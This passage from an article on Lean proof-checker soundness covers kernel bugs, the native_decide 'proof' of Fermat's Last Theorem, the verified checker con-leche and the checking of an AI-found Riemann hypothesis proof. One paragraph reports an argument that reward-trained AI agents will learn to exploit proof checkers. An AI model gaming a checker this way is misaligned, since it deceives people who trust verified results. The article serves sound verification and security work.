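Paulson also objected that kernels like Lean's contain too much. In the HOL systems, a program outside the kernel constructs each new datatype from simpler notions and proves that the datatype has the right properties. If that program has a bug, the construction fails and no false theorem results. Lean's kernel contains the rules for datatypes, and the Collatz bug was in those rules. Appel had similarly moved typing rules out of the trusted part of proof-carrying code.

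The Lean developers' reply addresses a different danger, that of malicious code interfering with the kernel. A proof object can be exported from the program that made it, so a kernel can check it in a separate process that the malicious code can't reach. De Moura calls this isolation one of the main advantages of proof objects. Hulin's bug supports his point, since it threatened only people who ran untrusted code alongside the kernel.

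Lean can have both a small kernel, which reduces the number of mistakes in the rules, and a separate process, which prevents tampering. In August, Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, released a tool that rebuilds Lean's datatypes from five basic ones and proves that the usual rules hold for them. This is much like the HOL approach, applied before the proof object reaches a checker. Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler kernels.

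### When two checkers are not independent

Suppose a faulty proof that somebody wrote by accident has one chance in 1,000 of getting past any given kernel. If two kernels fail independently, both accept it with probability

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Now suppose that, of the faulty proofs the first kernel accepts, one in ten gets through because of a bug the second kernel shares. About one faulty proof in 10,000 then gets past both kernels, a hundred times as many as before. Kernels can come to share a bug through copying, as when lean4lean copied the official kernel's bug.

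Deliberate search is worse because the attacker does not submit proofs at random. The attacker needs only a usable bug in each kernel and a way to combine the two in one proof. If each kernel independently has a 20% chance of containing a bug that the attacker can find, and such bugs can always be combined, the probability of fooling both is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, rather than one in a million. A third such kernel would lower it to 0.8%.

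The figures are invented, but they show why independent kernels are still useful despite the Collatz case. Kumar's proof needed two bugs instead of one, and the second worked only against users who had not updated nanoda. Extra kernels protect very well against accidents, but less well against someone who studies them all.

The number of such attackers is uncertain. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* argues that AI agents trained with rewards for proofs that a checker accepts will learn to exploit the checker. Training that relies on VAL carries the same risk. But Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean unprompted.

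### A short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September, the security company Trail of Bits found a problem that improving the kernel would not have fixed. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a Lean function that extracts part of a string. If the requested position is extremely large, the function's logical definition returns an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string.

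Lean normally evaluates expressions by their definitions. The `native_decide` command instead runs compiled code, which is much faster, and accepts its answer. Trail of Bits used the definition to prove that a piece of text was empty and the compiled code to prove that it wasn't, then derived Fermat's Last Theorem from the contradiction.

The kernel followed its rules. `native_decide` adds an axiom stating that the compiled code gave the right answer, and in this case the axiom was false. Anyone who asked Lean to list the axioms behind the theorem would have seen this axiom. The bug was in Lean's runtime, not its kernel, and it could affect proofs, unlike the runtime overflow that Gopinathan's fuzzing exposed, which affected programs.

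Trail of Bits had been testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6. A Lean developer proposed a fix for the memory problem about 90 minutes after the report, and it was merged within roughly three hours. Correcting the remaining mismatch took five days. All stable versions up to 4.33.1 had the bug.

### Proving the checker correct

Even with more kernels and faster repairs, users remain exposed to undiscovered bugs. A proof that the checker is sound would rule out a whole class of them.

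Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis built in the 2000s, has a kernel of about 2,000 lines of Lisp. In 2014, Magnus Myreen and Davis used HOL4, an LCF-style proof assistant, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound and that the kernel follows it. They combined this with an earlier proof about the machine code of the Lisp system that runs the kernel to prove that Milawa, when run on that system, prints only true statements. Users still have to trust HOL4, the hardware, and the description of the processor. Appel's checker for machine code was about as small, but people had to check its soundness by reading it.

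Lean's logic is more complicated than Milawa's, and Carneiro's effort to verify lean4lean has taken years. When the Collatz bug appeared, the consistency proof did not yet cover datatypes. De Moura says trying to verify that part would have exposed the bug.

Breitner looked for a quicker way, and on 30 July he asked Claude for a version of nanoda that would use its own small LCF-style kernel to justify each of its steps in set theory. This resembles translation validation, because it would guarantee each accepted proof without proving anything about the checker in general. The program checked a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use.

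He then turned to proving a checker correct. That checker, con-leche, has shipped with Lean since October. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Falsehood has no model, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it. On Mathlib, con-leche also executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel and finishes in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

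The guarantee depends, among other things, on the set theory being consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Earlier logicians had established that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory with infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", which are extremely large infinite sets, is consistent. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, show that the two systems also prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

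Trust in con-leche also depends on the official Lean kernel, which checked its proof. This would be a problem only if the proof happened to exploit a kernel bug, and other kernels can recheck it. The Arena uses con-leche as one of its test files, and another kernel, nanoda, accepted it in 84.5 seconds.

Lean's compiler and runtime are a more practical worry, especially after the string bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and used the verification tool Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. de Moura considers it very unlikely that the Lean and Rust compilers have the same bug. This independence argument is more convincing for compilers than for kernels, since the two compilers have little in common and an attacker would have to find a usable bug in each. Milawa's proof covers the machine code, so it doesn't rely on such an argument.

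Lean 4.35.0 also added the `lake check` command, which exports a proof and rechecks it inside a sandbox. With the `--paranoid` option, it also runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron and a version of the official kernel that stops if something corrupts its memory.

### Checking the Riemann proof

These tools were about five weeks old when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, and it consisted of 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines.

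Eight days earlier, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) had set out four questions to ask about such a proof. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers them in turn:

1. Is the formal statement right? It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported file.
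3. Does it prove that statement? Two independent tools, comparator and con-leche's own comparison mode, confirmed that it does.
4. Is the proof valid? The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers accepted it.

The Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short enough to read: for every complex number *s* with ζ(*s*) = 0, if *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6, … and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The condition *s* ≠ 1 is there because zeta is undefined at 1, but functions in Lean must have a value everywhere.

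Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded these results on the evening of the release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 files | No errors |
| Listing the axioms | Only Lean's three standard ones |
| Lean's kernel, file by file | Accepted all |
| lean4lean, file by file | Accepted all, five of them after a higher step limit |
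| nanoda, on the exported proof | Accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, on the exported proof | Accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |

The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at first declined the proof because they did not support one of its datatypes. A newer version of con-leche supported the datatype, and con-ron had accepted the proof by the time the communities issued their statement the next day. The official kernel was still checking the exported file that evening because it uses only one thread.

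Each check rules out something that had gone wrong earlier in the year. Alpöge's files were for Lean 4.33.1, which still had the string bug, but the axiom list shows that the proof does not use `native_decide`. The checkers worked on an exported file, so metaprograms in the source could not interfere with them. A trick like the one in the Collatz disproof would have had to get past the repaired official kernel, an updated nanoda and a checker with a soundness proof.

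Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks at the University of Waterloo and found no errors. He and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, so Claude had a part in the proof, in con-leche and in much of the testing. The verdict doesn't depend on Claude's word, though, because people wrote the official kernel and nanoda, and anyone with enough computer memory can rerun them.

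The exported proof takes up 61.6 GB, and Sutherland recommends about 100 GB of RAM for rechecking it with comparator. Paulson complained about this burden. In return, outsiders can check the proof without running any of the code that produced it.

None of these checks required anyone to understand the argument. Rubinstein wrote a guide to it with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November the guide had 265 pages, but it still reduced the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it did not prove. A shorter, 76,000-line Lean version of the proof followed on 25 November, and Rubinstein checked that too.

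Most AI-generated proofs get far less attention. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which included some Lean code. According to Xena, nobody had systematically applied the four tests to them by mid-November. The size of Lean projects is also becoming a problem. De Moura mentions one with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and writes that the current way of running external kernels does not scale that far.
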